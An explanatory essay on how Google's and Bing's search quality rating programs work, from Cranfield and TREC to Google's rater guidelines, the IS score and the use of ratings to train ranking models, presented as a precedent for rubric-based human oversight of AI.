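# What Search Quality Rating Programs Teach About Rubric-Based Human Oversight of AI

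## What search quality rating programs are

A search quality rating program is an ongoing effort in which a search company pays people to score web pages and search results according to a written manual, and uses the scores to evaluate its ranking software. Google and Microsoft have both run such programs since about 2004. The people who score are called raters, though research papers also call them assessors, judges or labellers. A rater has no power over where a given page appears. Engineers aggregate scores across many queries to tell whether a new version of the software returns better results than the old one.

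The manual is a rubric, a written set of criteria and scale points that a rater must use to score something. Google publishes its rubric, which is known as the rating guidelines. The current edition, from September 2025, is 182 pages long, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google describes the document as a uniform definition of quality for all its raters.

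Rubric-based oversight applies the same arrangement to AI models. People, or other models standing in for people, score a model's answers against written criteria, and developers use the scores to compare versions of the model or to train it. Search is a precedent because for two decades it has had thousands of hired raters with a written standard, and an automated system that engineers tune to the scores. Publishers outside the program also have a strong reason to study what raters look for, because they gain or lose visitors with their place in the rankings. The two kinds of oversight already overlap in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. Google reports that it tested them with its search rating program before launch, and according to Rijo, the September 2025 guidelines added examples of how to rate them.

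### Why engineers need raters

Every change to a search engine's ranking formula improves some searches and worsens others, so a few good examples can't show whether the change helps overall. Huffman (2008), in *Search evaluation at Google*, used an invented case to explain why the evaluation team he led was needed. An engineer proposes to move every page whose title begins with the letter T up three places, and brings along several queries for which the results really do improve. Such examples exist even for an absurd rule, because almost any reshuffling of results will help somebody. The team therefore has to measure the balance of gains and losses over a representative sample of the affected queries. Google launched more than 450 changes in 2007, all of them after an evaluation of this sort.

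The choice of sample can reverse the result of an evaluation. Huffman describes an update that made the search engine treat more words as synonyms. The update looked quite positive on a plain sample of affected queries. The team then weighted the sample by how much users would notice each change, so that a change in the first three results counted for more than a swap between the ninth and tenth. The weighted sample showed that the update went much too far, treating "small" and "big" as synonyms in Chinese.

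People have to judge which results in a sample are better. The ranking software relies on clues such as how many good pages link to a page, and grading its results by the same clues would only confirm that it follows its own formula. In its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the program, Google acknowledges that its systems often cannot tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. Relevance is just as hard to assess, because a person who types "olympics" may want today's news, the medal table, the organisers' home page or a history of the games. In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, Sullivan (2020), writing as Google's public liaison for search, calls relevance and trustworthiness "ultimately human judgments".

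Google also evaluates search results by observing what users do. In a live experiment, it turns a change on for a small share of users, usually 0.1 percent or less at first, and compares their clicks, abandoned queries and time taken to choose a result with those of a control group. But people click before they have read the page, so a click reflects the headline's appeal. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, gave clickbait as the standard example when he testified at an antitrust trial in October 2023 (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). If Google demotes clickbait, users look for it further down, and the live experiment shows a loss. Nayak said that page quality is, at the margin, slightly anticorrelated with clicks, which is why Google's main quality measure, the IS score, is based on raters' judgments.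 He was Google's own witness and gave no figures for the correlation, though the mechanism is plausible.

### From Cranfield to TREC

The method takes its name from Cranfield in England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon tested library indexes in the 1950s and 1960s. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) traces it to a small trial in 1953, which Cleverdon and a colleague named Thorne set up to give librarians' arguments about cataloguing what Thorne called a "yardstick".

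In an American test from the same year, two groups, each with its own cataloguing system, searched 15,000 catalogue entries for 98 requests, and each group made its own relevance judgments. A relevance judgment is a rater's decision on whether, or how well, a document answers a query. The groups' judgments were quite different because they had read the requests differently and one group was more generous about what counted as relevant. Such disagreement has been a problem ever since. Cleverdon saw the trouble it caused in this test and decided to centralise the judgments in his own collections.

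Cleverdon's first large test, Cranfield I, required almost no relevance judgments. It ran 1,200 questions against four competing indexes of 18,000 papers. The questioners had designed each question to retrieve one particular paper, and the search succeeded if that paper came back. This made scoring simple but revealed little about the other papers a reader might have found useful. For Cranfield II, Cleverdon cut the collection to 1,400 documents and concentrated on judging their relevance. He asked the researchers behind some 200 recent papers to write down the question their paper addressed and to rate the relevance of each of its references to that question on a five-point scale. Students then checked every document against every question and sent anything the researchers had missed back to them for a decision.

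The product was a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and a list of relevance judgments connecting them. Once it exists, a researcher can run any number of search systems against it and compare them without asking the judges anything further. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the bargain in a lecture: Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, lists laboratory tests of this kind as cheaper and more diagnostic than studies of users, and also as "necessarily an abstraction", with relevance reduced to whether a document is on the topic. ("IR" is information retrieval, the research field behind search engines.)

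Checking every document against every question was feasible for 1,400 documents, but by the mid-1970s commercial systems were searching hundreds of thousands. The British researchers Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that a number of independent searches return. NIST put pooling into practice in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC. Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* reports 25 participating systems and about two gigabytes of newspaper, newswire, magazine and government text. The Cranfield collection had been 1.5 megabytes.

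Once TREC's format settled, NIST sent each research group the documents and 50 topics, and each group returned a ranked list of documents for every topic. NIST merged the top of each list, usually the first 100 documents, into a pool and sorted it by document number so that the assessor could not see how highly any system had ranked a document. The assessor marked each document relevant or not relevant. A document counted as relevant if any part of it was relevant, however small.

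Each topic came with a short "narrative" explaining which documents would count as relevant. For a topic on foreign textile imports and the US textile industry, the narrative explained that the impact could be good or bad, and that the industry included raw materials, dyeing, weaving, marketing and research. Each narrative was a small rubric for a single query. NIST also tried to have the person who wrote a topic judge its documents, so the assessor usually knew what the question meant. Newer test collections often have no narratives, as Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, and their assessors have to work out what was meant from the query alone.

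### The programs at Google and Bing

Raters for a web search engine nearly always judge queries typed by strangers, and they have one general manual instead of a narrative for each query. The other parts of the Cranfield method changed as well. The web is constantly updated, and Google receives many millions of new queries a day, so the company keeps drawing new samples. Besides checking that results were on topic, Huffman wanted evaluations to cover whether they were fresh, authoritative, comprehensive and free of spam. Even so, The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008), a post on a search researcher's blog, remarked that Google seemed to have embraced the Cranfield paradigm wholeheartedly.

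WebCrawler, an early search engine, had a similar commercial program in the 1990s, before Google did, according to Search Engine Land's *Google & Human Quality Reviews*. The earliest evidence of Google's program is a 22-page guideline last revised on 31 December 2003, which SEO Book's *Google Search Result Quality Evaluators* describes, and the job advertisements for raters that Google placed in 2004. The program became more widely known in June 2005, when Henk van Ess published details of it on his site under the name "Google Secret Evaluation Lab". Google called it the Rater Hub, and Search Engine Land thought "secret" was an exaggeration because Google had advertised the program. Later editions of the guidelines leaked several times before Google published the full text in 2015.

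Microsoft's program, the Human Relevance System, began soon after the company's search engine started to produce its own results in late 2004. Search Engine Land's *Yes, Bing Has Human Search Quality Raters* describes a 52-page guideline dated March 2012, which a former judge had passed to the site and which Microsoft confirmed as current. It has five grades, and each comes with a share of searchers whose intent the page should address:

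| Grade | Share of searchers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | at least 50% |
| Excellent | at least 25% |
| Good | at least 10% |
| Fair | at least 1% |
| Bad | less than 1% |

For example, the home page of the bookseller Barnes & Noble is an Excellent result for "buy books". The percentages reflect a judge's estimate of what other people meant by a short query, rather than a measurement.

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) draws on hundreds of millions of labels from hundreds of thousands of workers, collected in the ordinary course of developing Microsoft's Bing. For the ratings of overall page quality that the paper studies most closely, judges first had to read tens of pages of guidelines and examples and pass a qualifying test. Microsoft then kept auditing them by comparing their scores with those of their peers and of specialist auditors. An auditor's score used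 in this way is a gold label, a rating taken as correct, against which a company checks its raters or, more recently, its models. It may still be wrong, because the auditor did not type the query either, and may be better trained than the rater without knowing any more about what the searcher wanted.

### Who Google's raters are and what they do

Google reported about 16,000 raters in its 2023 overview: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they speak more than 80 languages. The regional numbers are not proportional to population, and Google notes that they vary with its operational needs. Outside vendors employ the raters, so most of the people who apply Google's definition of quality are not Google employees.

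Raters must study the guidelines and pass a test on them before they start. Google asks them to represent the users in their locale (a particular language and place), whose needs may differ from their own, and to keep their own opinions, religion and politics out of their ratings. Raters are therefore supposed to judge what other people would find useful and trustworthy, which is harder to know than their own preferences.

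A typical job begins with a sample of a few hundred queries. Raters may see one result at a time and score it on two scales. The Page Quality rating measures how well the page achieves its purpose and how far it can be trusted, and the Needs Met rating measures how well the result serves the person who typed the query. Raters may instead do a side-by-side test, in which they compare results with and without a proposed change and say which set is better and why. They also check smaller features, such as spelling corrections, where they say whether the original query was misspelled and whether the correction is right.

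Google has published yearly counts of its tests. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives the counts for 2016, Sullivan gives those for 2019, and Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives those for 2023.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 130,336 | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side tests | 18,015 | 62,937 | 124,942 |
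| Live experiments | 9,800 | over 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Changes launched | 1,653 | over 3,600 | 4,781 |

Google does not explain what it counts as one search quality test, so the first row is better read as a trend than as a count. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of side-by-side tests grew about sevenfold, and the number per launched change rose from eleven to twenty-six. Live experiments less than doubled over the same period and stopped growing after 2019. Going by these figures, Google came to rely more on its raters while its ranking software became far more capable.

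Engineers and data scientists, not raters, decide what Google launches. They review the results of all the tests and may weigh a good score from raters against a poor live experiment. Google also feeds the ratings to its ranking systems as positive and negative examples of search results, so raters can help shape the software.

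## How a rater turns a page into a rating

In a Page Quality task, the rater gets a web address, a grid for notes, a comment box and a slider. The slider has nine positions: five named points (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest) and a half-step between each pair of neighbours. A Needs Met task adds a query and has its own slider, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the September 2025 edition of the rating guidelines, sets out the procedure for both.

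### Page Quality

The rater starts with the page's purpose, because the rating measures how well the page achieves it. A page may exist to explain a disease, sell a backpack or show a video of a cat. Google ranks no helpful purpose above another, so a joke page can score as high as an encyclopedia article. But if the purpose is harmful, or if the page deceives people about it, the rating is Lowest whatever the page's other merits. One of Google's examples is an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk, on a site that promises to inform parents. Google considers the article's purpose deceptive because the site's terms of use describe its articles as a proof of concept for AI enthusiasts, not intended for the general public.

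Next the rater checks for harm. A page gets the Lowest rating if it encourages people to hurt themselves or others, promotes hatred of a group, or misinforms people in a dangerous way. Untrustworthy and spammy pages get Lowest too. Google bases the threshold on the most vulnerable people who might see the page. Pages on government and university sites are not exempt. A strong suspicion that a page is a scam is enough to rate it Lowest.

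If a page passes both checks, the rater assesses it more fully, starting with its main content, the part that directly serves the page's purpose. The rater considers how much effort, originality, and talent or skill went into that content and, for informational pages, whether it is accurate. To judge this, the rater uses the page, for example by reading the article, playing the game, or putting a product in the shopping cart. Advertisements don't count against a page unless they interfere with the content.

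Then the rater leaves the page and researches the reputation of the site and, if someone else wrote the content, of the author. Google suggests searching for the site's name while excluding results from the site itself, and tells raters to believe independent sources over the site's own account. In one example, a shop selling children's jungle gyms looks respectable, but reviews and a news article describe customers who paid and received nothing, so every page on the site gets Lowest. Raters don't lower a small site's rating just because nobody has written about it.

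The rater draws on all this evidence to assess E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand experience of the topic, and expertise means knowledge or skill. Authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source, as the government's passport page is for passport renewal. These three qualities help the rater judge trust, the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Trust matters most, so a financial scam has low E-E-A-T even if the person behind it is a very experienced and well-known scammer.

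How much trust a page needs depends on its topic. Google calls topics "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL, if they could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Topics fall along a spectrum. Evacuation routes for a tsunami are clearly YMYL, a weather forecast may be, and a list of music award winners is not. A rater who is unsure can ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. On clear YMYL topics, accuracy includes agreement with well-established expert consensus, and a site's reputation depends on what experts in the field think of it.

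Ordinary people can still make excellent pages on YMYL topics if they write about their own lives. A forum where patients describe coping with liver cancer treatment can have high E-E-A-T, while a comparison of treatments and life expectancies should come from experts. Personal experience and medical advice can be hard to tell apart, though. Google gives its Highest rating to a question-and-answer page about how long most cancer patients live, where people without medical training describe how long a relative survived, because it considers these answers experience and not medical advice.

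Finally the rater chooses a point on the scale:

| Rating | What puts a page there |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Any one serious fault, such as harm, deception or a complete lack of effort |
| Low | Any one milder fault, such as too little expertise for the topic or an exaggerated title |
| Medium | Nothing wrong but nothing special, or real strengths alongside a mild fault |
| High | No such fault, and at least one clear strength in content, reputation or E-E-A-T |
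| Highest | No such fault, and at least one of those strengths to a very high degree |

One serious fault is enough for a Lowest rating, whatever the page's good qualities, and Google states that a good reputation cannot make up for a lack of E-E-A-T. Raters should also be cautious in close calls, choosing the lower rating when torn between two and the middle one when torn between three.

### Needs Met

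For a Needs Met rating, the rater starts with the query and its locale. A query can have several meanings, and Google grades them by how many people are likely to have each in mind. Most Americans who type "hot dog" want the food. The obscure 1984 film *Hot Dog* is an "unlikely minor" interpretation, and an overheated pet is a "no chance" one. Location can change how likely each meaning is. In Austin, Texas, many people searching for "verbena" probably want a restaurant of that name, while people in Flint, Michigan, want the plant.

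Next the rater identifies the intent, meaning what the person is trying to do. There are four main types:

- **Know:** to find information, as with "barack obama". If the answer is short and most people would agree on it, as with "how tall is barack obama", the query is Know Simple.
- **Do:** to accomplish something, as with "pay parking ticket".
- **Website:** to reach a particular site or page, as with "reddit login".
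- **Visit-in-person:** to find somewhere to go, as with "gas stations".

Many queries have more than one intent. Someone who types "walmart" may want the nearest store, the online shop or news about the company.

The rater judges the result only after that. If it is an ordinary link, the rater follows it and rates the page behind it. If it is a box that answers the query on the results page, such as a weather forecast, its contents play a large part in the rating. The new examples for AI Overviews seem to mirror those for older answer boxes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

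| Rating | What the result offers |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific thing that all or almost all searchers want |
| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for any reasonable meaning of the query |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result for any reasonable meaning |
| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result for a reasonable meaning, or a helpful one for an unlikely meaning |
| Fails to Meet | Nothing useful to all or almost all searchers |

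Google simplified these definitions in November 2023 (*search quality rater guidelines update*, 2023). Most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result. People who type "knitting" may want patterns, videos or instructions, and no single page would satisfy them all. A result gets Fails to Meet, the lowest rating, if the searcher wants a specific piece of information and the result doesn't contain it. Even a trustworthy football site gets this rating if the searcher asked for the New York Jets' starting quarterback in 2001 and the site doesn't name him.

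### Why there are two scales

A result can get a high Needs Met rating and a low Page Quality rating, or the reverse. Google explains in section 14.0 of the guidelines that a Needs Met rating depends on both the query and the result, while a Page Quality rating does not depend on the query. Raters must therefore ignore the query when they judge the quality of the page. Rijo observes that even an excellent page can fail because it answers a different question.

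Scoring quality and relevance separately lets engineers distinguish a poor page on the right subject from a good page on the wrong subject. A combined score could be middling for both, even though the search engine overrated the first and misinterpreted the query for the second.

Official or accurate pages don't automatically get high Needs Met ratings. For one query, Google gives Moderately Meets to the official website of the actress Kristen Wiig because it has little content and nobody has updated it in years. A fan site with over 50,000 pictures gets Highly Meets for the same query. When a user asks which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in, a reliable page that mentions the county only in passing gets Slightly Meets.

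Page quality still affects the Needs Met rating, however. Harmful, untrustworthy or spammy results get Fails to Meet if the searcher is clearly not looking for such content. A medical page must agree with scientific consensus to earn Highly Meets, unless the searcher clearly wants an alternative view. These rules make a good Needs Met rating rare for a very bad page, though even a very good page can easily get a bad rating.

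### One query, three pages

In the introduction to its guidelines, Google gives "what are the symptoms of a heart attack?" as an example of a question typed at a critical moment in someone's life. It also names heart attack symptoms as a YMYL topic. Suppose the locale is English (US) and the search returns three pages, all invented for this example.

The query has one plausible meaning, and the user's location hardly matters. The intent is Know, but raters could disagree about whether it is also Know Simple. A list of symptoms might be short enough, and most doctors would agree on it. But Google warns that a short answer to a YMYL query can mislead, and tells raters to choose a lower rating when they are unsure about Fully Meets. A careful rater would probably rate the page no higher than Highly Meets, though another could defend Fully Meets.

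The first result is a well-known hospital's page on heart attack symptoms. Its purpose is to inform, its list is accurate and clear, and independent sources rank the hospital among the best in the country. Google gives Highest to a real hospital page with that kind of reputation, so this one gets Highest. An equally accurate page from a hospital with a good but modest reputation might get High. The well-known hospital's page gets Highly Meets for Needs Met.

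Another result is a heart charity's guide to recovering from valve surgery. Specialists wrote it, medical societies recommend it, and it is among the best pages on its subject, so its Page Quality rating is also Highest. But it never lists the symptoms of a heart attack, the information the searcher wants, so it is rated Fails to Meet. If it had a short passage on some symptoms, the rater could consider Slightly Meets. For the query "allergy symptoms", Google gives that rating to a news article about falling leaves that lists a few seasonal symptoms.

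The remaining page has a correct list of symptoms, copied from elsewhere, above a button for ordering herbal drops that supposedly stop a heart attack at home. It names no author, owner or address. The missing information alone would justify Lowest, the rating Google gives to an anonymous page about dry socket, a dental condition. The claim about the drops would too, because it contradicts medical consensus and could keep someone from calling an ambulance. Google also gives Lowest to a similar article that recommends crystals for cancer and links to a crystal shop. The list of symptoms answers the query, but the page still gets Fails to Meet because it is harmful and untrustworthy.

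| Invented page | Page Quality | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital page on heart attack symptoms | Highest | Highly Meets |
| Charity's guide to recovery from valve surgery | Highest | Fails to Meet |
| Anonymous page selling herbal drops | Lowest | Fails to Meet |

If the query were "recovery after heart valve surgery", the charity's guide would rise to Highly Meets and the hospital's list of symptoms would drop to Fails to Meet, but the Page Quality ratings would stay the same.

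### Rules, standards and examples

Some instructions in this procedure are firm rules. A page with a harmful purpose gets the Lowest rating, and so does a medical page with no information about who is responsible for it. Raters applying a rule don't have to weigh one quality against another, so two raters who agree on the facts should give the same rating. They may still disagree on whether the rule applies. Anyone can check whether a page names its owner, but deciding whether its purpose is harmful can take judgment.

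Other instructions are open-ended standards. Google asks whether content is "satisfying" or shows "adequate" effort, and repeatedly tells raters to use their judgment. A rater may give a High or Low rating for a reason the guidelines don't mention, and explain it in the comment box. Google wants its criteria to apply to every page, including pages that don't exist yet, and admits that no list of deceptive pages will ever be complete. Standards can cover unforeseen cases, but two raters can interpret "adequate" differently.

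The guidelines also contain hundreds of examples, counting sample queries, which make the vague words more definite. Three of the medical examples concern flu or stomach flu. A reference page on a respected medical site gets Highest. A page on how long flu lasts gets Low because nothing suggests that its author has medical expertise. A badly written page on curing stomach flu gets Lowest because its advice conflicts with standard medical guidance. A rater can compare a new health page with these three, which is easier than deciding in the abstract how much expertise is enough.

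Examples can also conflict with the rules. Google tells raters to use Low if advertisements or other features significantly distract from the main content. But it gives Medium to a forum page about washing ballet shoes, even though it lists this fault among the page's characteristics. Google's reason is that experienced dancers are giving useful advice, and it adds, "This is not a beauty contest!" A rater who follows the rule would give a similar page a lower rating than one who follows the example.

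The examples are also spread unevenly across the ratings. The main lists for Page Quality have 30 pages rated Lowest and 23 rated Highest, but only 6 rated Medium. Those for Needs Met have 24 examples of Fails to Meet and 4 of Moderately Meets. Google gives more guidance on bad pages because it considers them the hardest to identify. But it also tells raters to expect many Medium pages, which have the fewest examples for comparison.

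### Rating on behalf of other people

Raters are instructed to represent people in the locale and set personal opinion aside, so a rating is a prediction and can be wrong in a way that a report of the rater's own taste could not. A rater who finds a page offensive may still have to rate it High, and one who would love a result may have to rate it Slightly Meets because few other people would want it. Several of the definitions also refer to users as a group. A dominant interpretation is what most users mean by a query, and a Fully Meets result would completely satisfy all or almost all users.

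Raters have to consider different people at different points in the task. When they examine the main content, Google asks them to imagine someone very interested in the topic. When they assess harm, they have to think of the most vulnerable people. For the Needs Met rating, they have to consider everyone in the locale who might type the query. To judge medical accuracy, they have to find out what experts agree on, as far as the time for the task allows.

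Raters have little evidence about what these people want. They can research an unfamiliar query on the web, but Google warns them not to rely on its own top results, which may leave out some of the query's meanings, or to rate a page highly just because it ranks first. Raters who don't know the locale well enough should tell their employer, and those who still can't understand a query after research should hand the task back. Neither instruction helps when a rater is confident but wrong about what other people want.

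## How ratings become a quality score and training data

A single rater who misjudges what other people want does little harm, because Google combines each rating with many thousands of others. The main result is the IS ("information satisfaction") score, which Google's Pandu Nayak explained in testimony at the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

Raters score pairs of a query and one result. Google combines the ratings of a query's results into a score for that query, then combines the query scores into an overall score for the query set, a sample meant to represent what people search for. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and covers relevance and reliability. Google also tracks page quality separately, and sets yearly targets for both the overall score and page quality.

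To give the judge a sense of the scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by about half a point. The score would not fall further because many queries have no Wikipedia result, and where there is one, another decent page would often take its place.

### A worked example

*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) gives the weights for IS4@5, a version of the score that covers the top five positions on the results page. Oard, a University of Maryland professor who studies information retrieval, testified for the government. Each weight is 1 divided by the position, so the five weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. Raters judge every result without regard to its position, and Google applies the weights afterwards.

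The exact formula is not public, so this example assumes that each result has a single score from 0 to 100 and that a query's score is the weighted average of those scores. That average is the sum of each result's score times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The scores below are invented.

| Position | Weight | Result's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90 | 90.0 |
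| 2 | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 50 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80 | 16.0 |
| Total | 2.28 | | 157.5 |

The query scores 157.5 ÷ 2.28, or about 69. If a new version of the software swaps the first and fourth results, the useless page moves to the top and the score falls to about 39, even though the pages and their ratings are the same. A plain average would be 58 in both cases.

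A change in one query's score hardly affects the score for the whole set. In Nayak's example of a set of 15,000 queries, a 30-point fall on one query lowers the overall score by 0.002 points if all queries count equally. A loss of half a point, as in the Wikipedia case, could mean that one query in sixty lost 30 points, or that one in ten lost 5. Half a point is therefore a large change for a mature search engine.

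### Why most tests need few new ratings

Google stores its ratings and reuses them. Nayak described the process under cross-examination, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Raters first score all the results for the query set. To test an idea for improving the ranking, an engineer runs the same queries through the changed software. Most of the results are the same as before, perhaps in a different order, and already have ratings, so only the new ones go to raters.

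Engineers can therefore try out an idea quickly, with little or no approval. When the judge asked what a count of 616,386 tests measured, Nayak testified that it was the number of individual experiments. Google's published counts of search quality tests probably also count individual experiments. If so, most of those tests required little new work from raters, and the steep rise in their number since 2016 is better evidence that engineers experiment more often than that people rate more.

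### From a score to a launch

A better IS score is usually only the first step in testing an idea. Oard described the process as a funnel in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023). Engineers use the stored ratings to screen many ideas cheaply, run side-by-side tests on the promising ones, and then try them on real users.

Side-by-side tests cost more because raters have to compare the two sets of results again every time the software changes. But people are better at comparing things than at scoring them one by one. Oard's example was Olympic diving, where judges may score the same dive differently but can usually agree on which of two dives was better. Raters in a side-by-side test also see the results together, so they can notice how well the page works as a whole.

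In some live experiments, Google mixes results from both versions into one list instead of using a separate control group. It then applies a statistical technique to the clicks to work out which version is better.

By its own counts, Google ran an average of about 150 search quality tests, 26 side-by-side tests and 3.5 live experiments for each change it launched in 2023. These averages fit Oard's funnel, but the counts don't track individual ideas through it, and one change may need several rounds of each test.

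A committee then reviews a launch report containing all the results. It also considers how much computing capacity the change needs, how much it slows down the search engine and how much complexity it adds. The committee doesn't use a fixed formula to decide, because whether a number is good or bad depends on the change. For example, if Google starts showing answers directly on the results page, fewer people will click on anything, and that drop in clicks may be a sign of success.

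Google used these tests together for a change it launched in 2017. Navboost, one of its older ranking systems, records which results people clicked for past queries. Engineers wanted it to use 13 months of clicks instead of 18 so that they could process the data faster. They tested the change on a random sample of traffic, in a side-by-side test and in a live experiment. They found no meaningful difference in search quality, and Google launched the change.

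### Does a higher score mean better search?

Google had believed for years that a higher IS score meant a more helpful search engine, "almost as an article of faith", as Nayak put it. Its data scientists eventually ran experiments to test this. They used how much people search as a proxy for helpfulness, reasoning that people use a helpful search engine more often and for more tasks. Within the range they tested, they found a linear relationship between changes in the IS score and changes in usage. Nayak called this remarkable, because users don't know that anything has changed.

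The data scientists warned that the relationship might not hold for larger changes. If results became much worse, for example, Google might lose far more traffic than a straight line would predict. Google also redacted the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how much a one-point change affects usage.

Usage is an imperfect proxy too. Someone who gets poor results may search again, which could look like greater use depending on how Google counted. The finding is also about users in aggregate. Nayak accepted that a system with a high IS score might not be better for users, and that some users would be dissatisfied with a change that raised the score. He still thought the score was well correlated with helpfulness overall.

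The study seems to conflict with Nayak's other observation, that improvements in page quality tend to make live experiments come out slightly worse. If page quality is part of the IS score and makes people less likely to click, it is unclear why a higher IS score would lead them to search more. One possibility is that clicks show what attracts people at that moment, while usage depends more on whether they were glad they clicked. Nayak thought page quality was good for Google in the long term. Another possibility is that better relevance increases usage more than better page quality reduces it. The testimony doesn't separate the two, so the study is evidence for the IS score as a whole and much weaker evidence for the page quality part.

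### What ratings and clicks each miss

Google has far more clicks than ratings, and the clicks come from people who know what they were looking for. But users can click only on results that the search engine shows them. Ratings let an engineer evaluate a new ranking before any user has seen it, even if it includes pages that the old one ranked too low for most users to see.

Clicks are also scarce for rare (long-tail) queries, so they can be mostly noise, whereas on common queries the noise tends to average out. New pages are at a disadvantage too, because clicks build up over time. An old page may have thousands while a better one published this morning has none, and Google has to compensate for this or its results would go stale. As the clickbait example showed, a click is also poor evidence that a page deserves trust.

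Raters can assess any page Google gives them, but they have to guess what the searcher wanted. The government's lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, asked Nayak about someone who wants to hang a 500-pound picture and has done it before. That person can tell which results are useful, but a rater may not be able to. Nayak replied that the typical user, whom raters represent, probably hasn't hung such a picture and might want the basic steps. Rating for that user is reasonable for a general search engine, but the ratings may then undervalue pages that an expert would prefer. Google acknowledges in internal notes that raters have particular trouble with technical queries.

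Clicks can reveal differences between groups of users that a rater would be unlikely to guess. In a 2014 newsletter, Google engineers discussed the query "norton pub". People on desktops meant the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub called Norton. Two of the three most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help people searching from elsewhere, so Google also needed to know where users were. Navboost divides its data by device and location for this reason.

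Clicks are also available sooner than ratings. On the day of an attack in Nice, France, people who typed "nice pictures" mostly wanted news and photographs from the city. Google's Instant Glue system collects clicks and other interactions from the previous 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes, so it could detect the new meaning and stop Google from showing its usual block of pretty images. Raters may not see a query until two weeks later, and by then they may not remember what was happening when someone typed it.

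More clicks are not always worth having, though. Nayak said that each additional click adds less information than the one before, while the cost of processing the data keeps rising. The Navboost launch partly supports him, since Google removed more than a quarter of the system's data without harming its results. But 13 months of Google's clicks is still an enormous amount, so the launch doesn't show how a search engine with far fewer users would fare.

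### Ratings as training data

Google also uses the ratings to train its ranking systems. When someone enters a query, Google retrieves tens of thousands of pages from an index of hundreds of billions. It scores them using signals such as the words on the page, the links to it and past clicks, and keeps several hundred. Machine learning models then adjust the order near the top.

The three main models of this kind are RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed. RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015, estimates how relevant a page is to a query. Google runs it only on the top 20 or 30 results because it requires a lot of computation. DeepRank does a similar job but accounts for word order and context. RankEmbed represents queries and pages as points in a mathematical space and looks for pages close to the query, so it can also find pages that the older systems missed.

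Google trains all three partly on queries and clicks. It then fine-tunes them on ratings, meaning that it continues the training with a smaller set of examples that raters have scored. It can't train RankBrain on ratings alone. Oard listed six components that use both kinds of data:

| Component | How Google uses the ratings |
|---|---|
| Navboost | To set parameters so that the resulting rankings get the highest IS ratings |
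| RankBrain | To fine-tune the model |
| DeepRank | To fine-tune the model |
| QBST | To train the part that feeds its output into the ranking |
| Term Weighting | To train the part that feeds its output into the ranking |
| RankEmbed BERT, a later version of RankEmbed | As training data, along with documents, queries and click logs |

Even Navboost, which is built on clicks, depends on ratings to decide how those clicks should affect the ranking.

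According to an internal newsletter, this process seemed to give DeepRank the language skills and common sense "that raters rely on to guesstimate relevance", but not enough knowledge of the world to capture everything users prefer. The model can therefore learn to guess much as a rater would, which is useful when the rater would be right but means the model could also pick up the rater's mistakes.

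Google's position that no single rating moves a page up or down is accurate, but raters as a group do influence where pages appear. Each rating is one training example among a great many, so it changes the model's parameters only slightly and has almost no effect on the page it was about. Those parameters affect every query the model handles, however, so the ratings together can influence results that no rater has seen. For example, if raters score a page highly for one query, RankBrain may also rank that page higher for a query that differs only by a synonym, because it represents the two queries as nearby points.

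### Google, Bing and "teaching to the test"

Using ratings for both training and evaluation became an issue in the antitrust case. The government argued that Google's huge supply of user data gave it an advantage over competitors. Google hired Edward Fox, a computer science professor, to find out how much this data contributed to search quality.

For the experiment, Google made a frozen copy of its search engine and retrained the six components in the table with much less user data, to approximate the amount available to Microsoft's Bing. This lowered the IS4@5 score by 0.113 points (±0.117). Google's ordinary measurements put Bing 3.924 points (±0.328) behind Google. On Nayak's scale, the gap between the two search engines was almost eight times the effect of losing Wikipedia, and the drop from reducing user data was less than a quarter of the Wikipedia effect. Fox concluded that user data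 explained only about 3 percent of the gap.

Oard objected that Google was "teaching to the test". Google had tuned all six components to the kind of ratings that make up the IS score, while Microsoft could not tune Bing to a measure it had no access to. He compared the two companies to driving schools, one in America and one in Britain. Each school's students would do better on their own country's test, even if they were all equally good drivers. In the same way, Google's tuning would both improve its results and fit them to the peculiarities of the IS score, so the score would favor Google. Oard didn't accuse Google of cheating, and he expected a measurement by Microsoft to favor Bing.

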